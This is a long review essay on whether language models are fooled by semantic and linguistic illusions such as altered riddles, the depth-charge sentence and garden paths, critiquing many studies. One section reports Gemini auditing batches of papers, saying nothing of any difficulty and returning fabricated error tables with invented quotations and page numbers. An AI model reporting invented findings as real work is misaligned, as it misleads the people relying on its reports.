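### What happens when someone changes a famous riddle?

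A correct reply to the Moses question is now very weak evidence that a model notices semantic anomalies. Papers that print the question usually explain it too, so a model could have learnt to reply "It was Noah" without being any better at noticing wrong names elsewhere.

One way around this is to take a text that the model has probably memorised and change a detail. In a famous riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is no puzzle. The changed riddle resembles the Moses question in that one word differs in an otherwise familiar text, but here the change makes the remembered answer wrong without making the text false.

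Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, made 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and gave them to eleven models. The best models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often confidently repeating the original solution. Ambiguity in the altered puzzles is unlikely to explain much of the drop, because Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded a puzzle whenever a model gave an unexpected but logically valid answer.

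In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did the same with 30 riddles, nine models and 100 people. They also tested how well each model had memorised the originals by giving it the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word.

| | Riddles continued almost word for word | Correct on originals | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
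| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. In about nine out of ten wrong answers to altered riddles, the model answered as if the original trick were still there. This is good evidence that partial matching, or something close to it, happens in language models. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved 86% of the altered versions, so a model can memorise the original answer without being misled by it.

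Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people and models fail in opposite directions, since people did better on the altered riddles than on the originals. The comparison seems unfair to the models. The researchers excluded trials on which people already knew the riddle, and people solved only about half of the originals in the remaining trials, so most had no remembered answer to give by mistake. The Moses question is a better comparison because people know the original story, and they make much the same mistake as the models.

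Some of the models' answers may also be reasonable guesses about what the user meant. Few people would describe a cowboy who arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday, and then ask "How is this possible?", so a reader might well conclude that the user had misquoted the riddle. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that a model is right to expect a trick because nearly all texts that look like riddles have one. They reply that the model still failed to check whether the text it was given had one. This is fair, but it applies equally to people who answer "two" to the Moses question.

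None of the nine models wrote out extended reasoning before answering, so the results may not hold for the same models with reasoning switched on.

Memorised answers also raise scores on ordinary tests. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) collected 23,777 puzzles from an online forum and compared models on those posted after their training data ended. Scores dropped on these newer puzzles, and they dropped more for weaker models. Weaker models may depend more on having seen a puzzle before, or the newer puzzles may just be harder for them.

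### How do the models of late 2026 do?

No published test appears to give detection rates for Moses-type questions on the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from broader collections of easy or misleading questions.

SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, including trick questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge scored 83.7% on average. Its makers used to say on the website that this was higher than every model's score, including Claude Fable's 81.9%, but they have since crossed the claim out. Nine people is a very small sample, so the safest conclusion is that the best models now do about as well as ordinary people on this test.

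Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, collected 544 questions that are easy for people. They started from social media posts mocking models' mistakes, then wrote new questions of the same kinds so that models could not have seen them in training. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Each question belongs to a group of four close variants.

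The best five of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly every time, their average score fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the most consistent, at 92.4%. At the other extreme, one model had a gap of 80 percentage points between the share of groups it solved at least once and the share it solved consistently.

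The five best models solved something in every group at least once, so they probably had the ability that most of the questions required but sometimes failed to use it, much as people do in a semantic illusion. A test that asks each question once can easily miss these failures, because a model that accepts "Moses" one time in thirty will usually reject it on a single try.

Kelly and colleagues started from five kinds of mistake, including false assumptions, but the exam's overall scores also reflect counting, arithmetic, following instructions and reading images. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so wrong names and false assumptions in text can make up at most about a quarter of them, and probably much less.

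## Do models accept sentences that only seem to make sense?

Catching the error in the Moses question requires knowing who built the Ark. Other sentences contain errors that readers can catch without such knowledge, because the words don't fit together. Fluent speakers still accept these sentences, which linguists call linguistic illusions. If a language model accepts them too, the reason can't be that it lacks facts about the world.

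### Three sentences that fall apart

"More people have been to Russia than I have" is an example of the comparative illusion. Most readers accept the sentence and notice a problem only when they try to say what it means. The words up to "than" set up a comparison between two numbers of people, but "than I have", short for "than I have been to Russia", is about one person and gives no second number. "More people have been to Russia than have been to Iceland" works because both halves give a number of people. In *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (Zhang, Wang and Shain, 2025), 494 people rated such illusions about as acceptable as sound sentences.

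The depth-charge illusion, which Wason and Reich described in 1979, occurs when people read "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Nearly everyone takes it to mean that no head injury should be ignored, however trivial. But the sentence literally means that people may ignore every head injury, however trivial. Being trivial is normally a reason to ignore an injury, whereas "too trivial to be ignored" describes an injury so trivial that nobody may ignore it, and "No head injury" denies that any such injury exists. "No missile is too small to be banned" has the same form, and readers correctly take it to mean that all missiles should be banned.

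The third illusion depends on words like "ever", which linguists call negative polarity items because they normally need a negative such as "no" to govern them. "No hunter will ever shoot a bear" is grammatical, but "The hunter will ever shoot a bear" is not. "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear" is also ungrammatical, because the "no" is part of the description of the hunter and does not govern "ever". People accept this sentence mainly when they have to judge quickly or read one word at a time, so this illusion depends on hurry more clearly than the other two.

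To catch the error in the Moses question, a reader has to compare one name with one remembered story. The comparative illusion requires the reader to rebuild a missing phrase and check that the two halves are comparable. To judge "ever", the reader has to track which clause the "no" belongs to. The depth-charge sentence requires combining several negative ideas in the right order. Knowing the Bible helps a reader catch the Moses error, but general knowledge makes the depth-charge error harder to catch, because the wrong reading fits the fact that head injuries are dangerous.

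### What did the early tests find?

*Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) tested all three illusions on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The GPT-3 version was davinci-003, which Hagendorff and colleagues also tested. Each illusion had 32 sets of sentences, and each set included an illusion sentence, an acceptable sentence and a plainly bad one. The bad counterpart of the depth-charge sentence was "Some head injury is too trivial to be ignored".

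The researchers did not ask the models anything. They measured the surprisal of one critical word, such as "ignored" or "ever", and the perplexity of the whole sentence:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per word)

A model that shares the human illusion should give the illusory sentence a lower score than the bad one. This happened in eight of the 24 combinations of three illusions, four models and two measures. All four models showed the "ever" illusion by surprisal, but none did by perplexity. Only BERT and RoBERTa showed the comparative illusion, and only by perplexity. Only RoBERTa and GPT-3 showed the depth-charge illusion, and only by surprisal.

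A model could avoid an illusion by reading the sentence literally or by failing to make sense of it at all. The models apparently did not read literally. "No head injury is too trivial to not be ignored" is clumsy but true, and all four models preferred implausible sentences of this form to plausible ones. They also showed illusions that people don't have. By surprisal, all four showed one when "never" replaced "no" in the sentence about the hunter.

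These models are tiny or obsolete by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The disagreement between the two measures is more worrying, because both come from the same probabilities.

### Did GPT-4o-mini read the comparative illusion as people do?

Cong and Rayz (2025), in *Language models demonstrate the good-enough processing seen in humans*, tested a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, on the comparative illusion and measured surprisal in older open models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2. Their sentences came from an earlier study by Kelley and differed only in the phrase before "did". The version that makes sense was "More Brazilians made sandwiches than Americans did". Changing "Americans" to "the Americans" gives a strong illusion, and changing it to "the American" gives a weak one.

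GPT-4o-mini rated each sentence for acceptability from 1 to 7. Cong and Rayz estimated the human figures in the table from the charts in Kelley's study.

| Phrase before "did" | GPT-4o-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Americans (sound) | 5.55 | about 6.5 |
| the Americans (strong illusion) | 5.50 | about 5.5 |
| the American (weak illusion) | 5.10 | about 4.5 |

The order is the same, but the model barely distinguished sound comparisons from strong illusions. There seem to have been 20 sentences of each kind, and the ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. Even the gap of 0.40 between the strong and weak illusions is only about twice its standard error. The model did give low ratings to plainly bad sentences, which averaged 3.05. It therefore seems to have treated the strong illusion as being as good as a sound comparison, which would make it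 more susceptible to the illusion than Kelley's participants.

Cong and Rayz then asked who had made fewer sandwiches, giving GPT-4o-mini and 24 people the options "Americans", "The Americans", "The American" and "None of the above". For the strong illusion, people chose "The Americans" 91% of the time and the model 89%. For the weak one, people chose "The American" 93% of the time and the model 75%. People and the model hardly ever chose "None of the above".

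The researchers interpret this as good-enough processing. They reason that someone who had repaired the sentence would choose "Americans", the phrase in the sound version, while a shallow reader would repeat the last phrase they saw. But Zhang, Wang and Shain list another repair, inserting "of the", which here would give "More of the Brazilians made sandwiches than the Americans did". A reader who made this repair would also answer "The Americans". The question is also leading, because asking who made fewer sandwiches implies that the sentence made a valid comparison. So these answers fit shallow reading and repair equally well.

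The surprisal results gave a different order. Averaged over whole sentences, surprisal did not reliably separate the sound comparisons from either illusion. At the word "did", it was highest for the weak illusion, lower for the sound sentence and lowest for the strong illusion, so the word was more predictable in the strong illusion than in the sentence that made sense. Cong and Rayz take this as a sign that the illusion fooled the models even more than it fools people. I think that conclusion is too quick, since "More Brazilians made sandwiches than Americans" is already a complete sentence without "did".

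 The word "did" may therefore be less expected after "Americans" for reasons unrelated to whether the comparison makes sense.

In a last test, Cong and Rayz replaced the nouns with invented words such as "vun" and "kad". GPT-4o-mini's ratings fell to between 4.2 and 4.4 but stayed in the same order. Replacing both nouns removed the differences in GPT-2's surprisal, so the effects depended partly on familiar words, not just on grammar.

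Cong and Rayz conclude that models show good-enough processing, with no solid evidence of rational inference. Good-enough processing is plausible for GPT-4o-mini, which accepted nonsensical sentences that seemed to make sense. The conclusion about rational inference is weaker, because the test of interpretation could not have detected most repairs. The study also can't show how much answers and surprisal differ within one model, since the ratings came from GPT-4o-mini and the surprisals apparently came from the other models.

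### Which measure should one believe?

Hu and Levy found that probabilities often reveal more than prompted answers, but later work has shown limits to this finding. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) confirms that only sufficiently large models can answer questions about sentences well. But for sentences unlike those a model typically writes, such answers can be more reliable than probabilities. This matters for linguistic illusions, which are unusual sentences.

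*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) examines general statements such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria", which people accept although few mosquitoes do. The models' answers agreed with people's ratings better than the models' probabilities did, probably because the statements had no words in common, so the probabilities also reflected the words' length and rarity and how often people write such things. Probabilities are therefore most useful for comparing sentences that differ in a single word, and even then, changing that word can affect what is likely to come next, as with "did".

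Prompted answers also have faults. Models asked to choose between two sentences often favour one because of its position, so *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) presents every pair in both orders. Still, a model's answers matter more than its probabilities to someone using it as a reviewer, because a low probability doesn't help them if the model never objects to the sentence.

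### Can models settle the argument about people?

*What can LLMs tell us about the mechanisms behind polarity illusions* (Paape, 2026) uses models to test theories of human reading. Paape considers only "bare" models, which are trained to predict the next word and have no further training for conversation or reasoning. He argues that a reader needs some idea of what the writer was thinking to treat an odd sentence as a slip, and that a bare model can't plausibly have such an idea. If bare models show the same illusions as people, this kind of rational inference isn't necessary to explain the illusions.

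Paape tested this on Pythia, a family of models of different sizes that all learnt from the same text. He gave them beginnings such as "No detail is too small to be" and collected the 50 most probable three-token continuations. "Noticed" makes sense literally, while "missed" only seems to make sense. He compared the total probability of each kind of continuation rather than relying on the surprisal of a single word chosen in advance.

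The illusion with "ever" weakened as the models grew, and the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, did not show it. By contrast, the depth-charge illusion was largely absent from the smaller models and stronger in the larger ones, though still weaker than in people. Paape suggests that small models may ignore the beginning of the sentence and complete "too small to be" on its own, which happens to give the right answer.

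His argument depends on what rational inference involves. In a reply to an earlier paper of his, Zhang, Wang and Shain argue that the theory describes the result of a reader's calculation, not the steps, so it doesn't require readers to notice the error or think about the writer. On that view, a model trained on a lot of text, including text with slips, might learn to favour likely intentions without anything like a theory of other minds. ChatGPT's answers about the mother, the daughter and the candle followed the pattern that rational inference predicts, but Vicuna's did not, and ChatGPT had been trained to do more than predict text.

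There is also good evidence for rational inference in people. In earlier work on the comparative illusion, people most often took the writer to mean "People have been to Russia more than I have". Other participants judged this meaning the most likely to be miswritten as the faulty sentence. Zhang, Wang and Shain made a numerical prediction from this idea, using language models to help estimate how likely each intended sentence was. The prediction matched fine differences in the ratings. For example, sentences with "than I have" fool people more than those with "than the teacher has".

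Another difficulty for Paape's argument is that the models learnt from text written by people. Some linguists think that "No X is too Y to Z" has become an idiom with its own meaning, like "head over heels". Larger models should be better at learning a rare idiom, and Paape considers this a strong explanation of his results. But the models would have learnt the idiom from people, who may have started writing it because of shallow reading, rational inference or both. The experiment shows that a system can reproduce the illusion without reasoning about slips, but it can't show how the illusion arose in people.

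### Do models lose track of a short story?

An error can also conflict with something earlier in the same text. In a coherence illusion, an inconsistent text seems consistent because a word matches the wrong thing earlier in it. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested for this illusion in ten models that had learnt at least some Dutch, using stories from experiments with people.

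In one story, Megan finds a bowl of fruit in a hotel lobby. She eats a yellow fruit but not a green one, and each is either an apple or a pear, depending on the version. The next morning, she "again" eats an apple, which makes sense only if she ate an apple the first time. The fruit she didn't eat should make no difference, so it serves as a distractor. There were 36 sets of stories like this, each with four versions. The table gives the average surprisal of the object in the last sentence ("apple" in this story) for GEITje, a Dutch model with seven billion parameters.

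| Megan ate | Megan did not eat | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| an apple | an apple | 3.6 |
| an apple | a pear | 4.7 |
| a pear | an apple | 8.5 |
| a pear | a pear | 17.4 |

In the last two versions, "again" is wrong. Mentioning the apple she didn't eat cut the surprisal by about nine bits, making the word several hundred times more probable. But the surprisal was still about five bits higher than in the matching coherent story, so the distractor hid much of the error but not all of it. All the models showed the same order of surprisal on these stories. People also read the incoherent ending faster when the distractor matches. The researchers compared two models with eye-tracking data, and the models' surprisals helped predict how long people looked at the critical words.

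Repetition, rather than an illusion of coherence, could produce much of this difference. Models tend to give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared, relevant or not, and "apple" appears earlier in the third version but not in the fourth. Running the same stories without "again" would help to separate the two explanations. If the distractor lowered surprisal just as much, the effect would have little to do with whether the story makes sense.

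Takmaz and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model responsible. An attention head is a component that determines how much each earlier word contributes to processing the current one. In a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2 model, they measured how widely each head spread its attention when the model reached "again". They then switched off, as a group, the 25 heads whose attention spread differed most between the third and fourth versions. Most of these heads were in the later layers.

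Surprisal changed in the first three versions but not in the fourth. The same heads had a similar effect in stories with two characters, but in stories with "too" instead of "again" they affected every version. The researchers conclude that true and illusory coherence share a mechanism. A comparison with 25 randomly chosen heads would make the result more convincing. Heads that only copy repeated words could also produce a similar pattern.

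They also trained a simple classifier to identify the version of a story from the model's internal activity. Its accuracy reached 72%, compared with 25% for guessing, and most of its errors confused the coherent versions with the illusory one. The 72% is slightly inflated because it comes from the training round that did best on the test stories. Still, much of the information needed to detect the error was present in the model.

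### Do garden-path sentences mislead models too?

In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted, then have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "ran". Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. Unlike the illusions above, it is grammatical and has a sensible meaning. Readers go wrong when they keep believing their first interpretation.

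Surprisal greatly underestimates how much garden-path sentences slow readers. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, describe an experiment in which one type of garden path slowed people by more than 300 milliseconds. GPT-2's surprisal rose by about four bits at the same point. In ordinary text, each bit adds about two milliseconds of reading time, so the predicted delay is about eight milliseconds, nearly 40 times too short. Models may keep more interpretations open than people can, but that would explain only part of the gap. Timkey and colleagues built models that could keep between one and 1,000 interpretations, and allowing fewer increased the predicted delay, but nowhere near enough. People probably also do some extra work to rebuild the sentence, which the probability of the next word does not capture.

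Comprehension questions allow a more direct comparison. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, showed people one sentence each, a word at a time, and gave them five seconds to answer. People were right 95% of the time on simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?", but only 37% of the time on questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?", where the researchers counted "no" as correct. The best model, o1-preview, averaged 78%. Many models did poorly on the same kinds of sentence as people did, and larger models' results were closer to people's.

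Counting only "no" as correct is harsh, though, because the sentence doesn't say what the man hunted, and a deer is a fair guess. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer is "not necessarily". People usually said "yes" even after "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which has no garden path, so many of the errors must come from guessing what is plausible.

Two other tests are harder to explain this way. The researchers asked models to split each sentence in two. Nearly all the models were right over 90% of the time on sentences without a garden path, but every model did worse on the garden-path versions. The image generator DALL-E 3 drew a boy washing a dog for "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", but not when the clauses were in the other order. So the misleading word order affects models even though they have the whole sentence available at once.

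*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), by the same researchers, tested 31 models on four types of garden path, the depth-charge illusion and two other structures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the figure for an easier version of each sentence in brackets.

| Sentence | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
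| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 13 (19) | 42 (42) | 32 (27) |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | 30 | 47 (58) | 45 (53) |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | 19 | 59 (78) | 45 (80) |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | 42 | 88 (98) | 65 (98) |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | 28 | 32 (78) | 83 (94) |

The easier version helped neither model in the first row, which again suggests that plausible guessing was the main problem. It helped both models in the third and fourth rows, so the garden path itself caused errors there.

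On the depth-charge sentences, GPT-4o did about as badly as people, while GPT-5 usually gave the correct, literal answer. The question was whether one can ignore head injuries, and the correct answer was "yes". A model that answers "yes" to everything would do well, which may be why one of the smallest models, Llama-1B, scored 80%. A bias toward "yes" is unlikely to explain GPT-5's result, because GPT-5 correctly answered "no" to all the questions about another sentence structure.

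The people in this study could not reread, so hurry may explain some of their errors. But the depth-charge illusion is known to persist even after careful explanation. A literal answer also isn't always what a user needs. Someone who writes that no head injury is too trivial to be ignored almost certainly wants readers to take head injuries seriously. A good reviewer would point out that the sentence literally means the opposite, but the models could not do that because they were asked a yes-or-no question.

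The GPT-5 figures in the table come from its low reasoning setting. On the high setting, its scores on the four garden paths rose by 29 to 55 percentage points, while its score on the depth-charge sentences fell by one.

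## What plays the part of hurry in a language model?

People in a hurry skip words, forget the beginning of a sentence before they reach the end, or stop checking too soon. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, doesn't skip or forget in this way, because it processes every token it receives and can draw on all the earlier ones when it predicts the next one. Oh and Linzen (2025) point out in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that this access to earlier text doesn't fade with time and can cover tens of thousands of words or more. When a passage repeats word for word, models can give the repeated words a probability close to one, while people predict them much less accurately.

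The difference matters in sentences that strain human memory. Readers struggle to work out what ate the malt in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" (the rat did), but models' probabilities don't predict how much people slow down there. Oh and Linzen describe several studies in which models matched human reading times better after researchers weakened the models' access to earlier words.

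A model doesn't necessarily use everything it has access to, though. Its attention heads may give an earlier word almost no weight, so it can process "Moses" and still produce an answer that depends almost entirely on "animals" and "Ark".

A standard transformer also does roughly the same amount of computation on every token, because an odd word passes through as many layers as an ordinary one. A person who notices something odd can slow down or reread, but a model can do more computation on a sentence only by writing more tokens, as it does when it writes out its reasoning.

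A model's layers may loosely correspond to human processing time. Lepori (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested 20 open models in six domains and found that measures of how the calculation developed from layer to layer improved predictions of human processing, compared with the final output alone. But models normally run through all their layers, so this correspondence doesn't explain what would make a model stop early.

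Researchers can build models with fewer layers. Asami and Sugawara (2024), in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, trained 24 versions of BERT to judge what follows from sentences such as "The ball kicked the boy". On average, the two-layer versions matched people's answers 58.7% of the time and the eight-layer versions 63.7%, with little gain from further layers. Asami and Sugawara conclude that human-like shallow reading doesn't need a deep network. But the two-layer versions were hardly better than guessing, and comparing separate networks is more like comparing different people than hurrying one person.

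### How can one measure the depth of a reading?

Li and Futrell (2024), in *An information-theoretic model of shallow and deep language comprehension*, define depth in bits. One of their examples is "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote", in which the writer presumably meant "anecdote". If x is the word on the page and w is a possible interpretation of it, the probability of w after processing time t is

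p(w | x) ∝ p₀(w) × e^(−λ₀ · t · d(w, x))

Here p₀(w) is how strongly the reader expected w before seeing the word. The distortion d(w, x) is the combined difference in spelling and meaning between w and the printed word, and is zero for an exact match. The constant λ₀ sets how quickly evidence from the page accumulates. The exponential penalizes interpretations that don't match the page, and the penalty grows with time. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to one.

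At time zero there is no penalty, so the reader relies entirely on expectation. In a simulation that used GPT-2's expectations, the most likely word at this point was "story". "Anecdote" soon overtook it, because it is expected and also looks like the printed word. "Antidote" became the most likely word only after more processing.

Depth measures how far the reader has moved from those initial expectations. For a single word, it is

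D(t) = Σ p(w | x) × log₂ [p(w | x) / p₀(w)]

where the sum covers all the interpretations. Depth starts at zero and ends at the surprisal of the printed word, when the reader has extracted all the information in it. In the example, "antidote" replaced "anecdote" at about 5 bits.

The formula also describes impostor strength more precisely. Suppose, as before, that a reader expects "Noah" with a probability of 1/2, "Moses" with 1/32 and "Nixon" with 1/65,536. "Moses" starts 4 bits behind "Noah" and "Nixon" starts 15 bits behind, so a reader needs almost four times as much evidence to accept that the word is "Nixon" as to accept that it is "Moses". But Nixon is less like Noah, so the evidence builds up faster. Readers will catch "Nixon" sooner only if it is more than 3.75 times as far from "Noah" as "Moses" is. That seems plausible, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

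Li and Futrell define effort as the rate at which depth increases. For "antidote", effort rises twice, first when "anecdote" becomes the leading candidate and again when "antidote" replaces it. They assume that readers move on to the next word once effort falls below a threshold, so a reader may move on between the two rises and keep the wrong word. This could explain why people miss errors even without a deadline, since further processing seems to achieve very little just before it would reveal the error.

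The model reproduced the pattern of brain responses in two experiments, including the N400 and the later positive wave. It also correctly ranked three types of garden-path sentence by how much they slow readers, which surprisal alone did not do. The fit to the brain responses is less impressive because Li and Futrell chose the relative weight of spelling and meaning separately for each experiment, by inspecting the results.

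This model can express both good-enough processing and rational inference, so it doesn't settle the argument between them. If λ₀t is fixed at 1 and distance means how unlikely it is that a writer who intended w would write x, the formula becomes the rule for rational inference.

In principle, researchers could measure depth in a language model too, by comparing its probabilities for different interpretations before and after it processes a word. It is less clear what t would be. Li and Futrell used GPT-2 to supply the reader's expectations and to measure how far apart words are in meaning. They didn't track how GPT-2 itself interprets a word, so their results don't show that a model's interpretation deepens in this way.

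### Does a second task make models rely on plausibility?

Psychologists often limit how much thought people can give one task by giving them another at the same time. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, did this to seven models by mixing sums into sentences. One sentence begins "The cocktail blended the bartender" and continues with two unrelated clauses. The question is "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?", and the correct answer is no. A model that answers yes has relied on what usually happens in bars instead of the sentence's wording.

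Emura and Sugawara tested the models in three conditions. In the single task, the models saw only the sentence and the question. In the noisy task, sums were mixed into the sentence, which began "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender x5633", and the models were told to ignore them. In the dual task, the models saw the same mixture but had to work out each sum (here 5 + 6) before answering the question. The numbers had one to 30 digits. They excluded trials with wrong sums, so a model couldn't do well by neglecting the arithmetic.

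Their measure starts with the plausibility gap in each condition:

gap = accuracy on plausible sentences − accuracy on implausible sentences

They then compared the gaps for each item:

D(dual, single) = gap in dual task − gap in single task

D(dual, noisy) = gap in dual task − gap in noisy task

This method is called difference-in-differences. If the arithmetic just made a model worse at everything, accuracy would fall equally for both kinds of sentence and both differences would be zero. A positive value means accuracy fell more for implausible sentences. The comparison with the noisy task matters most, because the input in both tasks contains the same jumble of words and numbers.

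In four of the six sentence structures tested, GPT-4o relied more on plausibility in the dual task than in the single or noisy task. So did o3-mini and o4-mini, although their accuracy stayed close to 100%. The other four models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3) generally did worse in the noisy and dual tasks than in the single task, with no clear difference between the two. The sums generally hurt these models' performance even when the models were instructed to ignore them.

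The first three models made the most mistakes on sentences such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift", and GPT-4o also often failed on "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". Without the grammatical words, these become "chef send friend gift" and "bartender blend cocktail", which describe ordinary events. The models therefore seem to have relied on the main words and their order, much as people do when they miss that the survivors of a crash are alive.

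Emura and Sugawara also recruited 33 people, who did only the easiest sums. They kept the results of the 14 who met accuracy requirements like those set for the models.

| | Single task | Noisy task | Dual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible sentences | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Implausible sentences | 92% | 84% | 75% |
| Gap, before rounding | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.064 |

The accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences more than doubled from the single task to the dual task, but the sample was too small for Emura and Sugawara to run statistical tests. The gap also doesn't grow when measured in odds. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times as high for plausible sentences as for implausible ones in the single task, and about 1.5 times as high in the dual task. By this measure, the extra task made people worse at both kinds of sentence without making them rely more on plausibility.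 Earlier experiments, which used other tasks, give better evidence that people under load rely more on plausibility.

Emura and Sugawara conclude that the second task uses up resources that the models need to understand the sentence. That may be so, but the dual task differs from the noisy one in other ways. Its instructions tell the model to put the sums ahead of the question, and the model writes out all the sums before it answers. By then the arithmetic is finished, and the network does as much computation on the next token as it would have without the sums. The drop could therefore come from the instruction, or from the extra text between the sentence and the answer. The 30-digit sums, which caused the most errors, also produce the most text. Asking for the answer before the sums, or having the model copy out the numbers without adding them, would help to separate these explanations.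 Emura and Sugawara acknowledge that other prompts might give different results.

Making a sentence longer didn't have the same effect in the earlier study by Asami and Sugawara. Its 304 participants answered 92.8% of questions correctly after one-clause sentences, 86.2% after two clauses and 80.9% after three. But they did almost as well on implausible sentences overall (85.4%) as on plausible ones (87.9%). The errors came mainly from questions whose correct answer was "no", so people seem to have remembered the words but not who did what to whom. The full-size BERT model's accuracy also fell, from 74.1% with one clause to 65.1% with three.

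People could no longer see the sentence when the question appeared, which would explain why length mattered. BERT's input included the whole text, and it still did worse with longer sentences. However, BERT is a much older and weaker model than GPT-4o, so the two studies don't show that a competing task affects a given model differently from a longer sentence.

### Do models miss more in long texts?

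Three clauses are a very short text by current standards. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested longer texts by planting contradictions in stories. They took a fact from the beginning of a story, had a model rewrite the story as if that fact were false, and joined the original beginning to the rest of the rewritten version. People then checked that each combined story contradicted itself. Half the stories in the test were unaltered, so guessing would score about 50%.

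Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged whether a story contained a contradiction 76% of the time when the stories averaged 731 words, matching the score of nine English students. It scored 56% when they averaged 2,703 words. OpenAI's o1 fell from 70% on the shorter stories to 61% on the longer ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning text fell from 73% to 54%.

One likely reason is the number of possible contradictions. If a reader has to compare every sentence with every other, a text nearly four times as long requires about fourteen times as many comparisons. A transformer has access to all the sentences but may not make all the relevant comparisons. However, the longer stories came from a different collection, so some of the difference may be due to the stories themselves. Nobody tested people on the longer stories, so we don't know whether they would have done any better.

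People and models also made different mistakes. People mostly overlooked details, while models often wrongly flagged things as contradictions, such as a character's bluff or magic in a fairy tale. The best models found more of the real contradictions than people did but also raised more false alarms. One would not expect this pattern from a reader who was only hurried.

### What happened when Gemini had to check many documents?

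Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) report a much worse failure in *When Auditors Fabricate*. They planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a spelling mistake, a reversed claim (such as "robust" changed to "fragile") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain"). They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

| Test | Papers | Errors found | Rate | 95% interval |
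|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single papers | 2 | 3 of 6 | 50% | 19–81% |
| Small batches | 10 | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42–75% |
| Large batches | 48 | 4 of 144 | 2.8% | 1–7% |

The first two rates are statistically indistinguishable, but the drop in the third is far too large to be chance. Gemini reported no difficulty with the large batches, but it returned tables of errors that were in none of the papers, including "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", with page numbers and the supposed original wording.

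Parekh and colleagues describe this as a failure of scale, but the batches were not very different in size. The small ones contained seven and three papers, and the 48 papers in the last test came in six batches of eight. Gemini found 15 of 21 errors (71%) in the batch of seven, and an eighth paper can hardly explain a drop to 3%. The accumulated text might explain it if all six batches were in one conversation, but Parekh and colleagues don't report whether they were.

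More likely, Gemini never received most of the text. Parekh and colleagues gave it links to the papers to fetch, and they acknowledge that they can't separate overload from failed retrieval. The phrases Gemini invented suggest failed retrieval. A hurried reader with a real document would probably still notice some of the planted phrases, but a model with no document could produce a convincing table of absurd phrases because it had been asked for them. Gemini may have received fragments of some papers, since in one case it reported "disco dance" where the planted phrase was "volcano dance".

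The collapse is therefore weak evidence of inattention. Pasting the papers into the prompt, with the same batch sizes, would show how much of the collapse remains. The results on single papers and small batches are more relevant to semantic illusions, because there Gemini evidently had at least some of the text. It found nine of the 12 absurd phrases but only six of the 12 reversed claims, and people likewise notice weak impostors more often than strong ones. With only 12 of each, though, the difference could easily be chance.

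### Does damaged text have the same effect as hurry?

Sometimes a model receives the text, but the text is hard to read. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces inside words, as faulty scanning software sometimes does, and asked models to list the lines that differed between two versions of a document. They varied the share of gaps between letters that they filled with spaces, from none to all. At the maximum, every letter stood alone.

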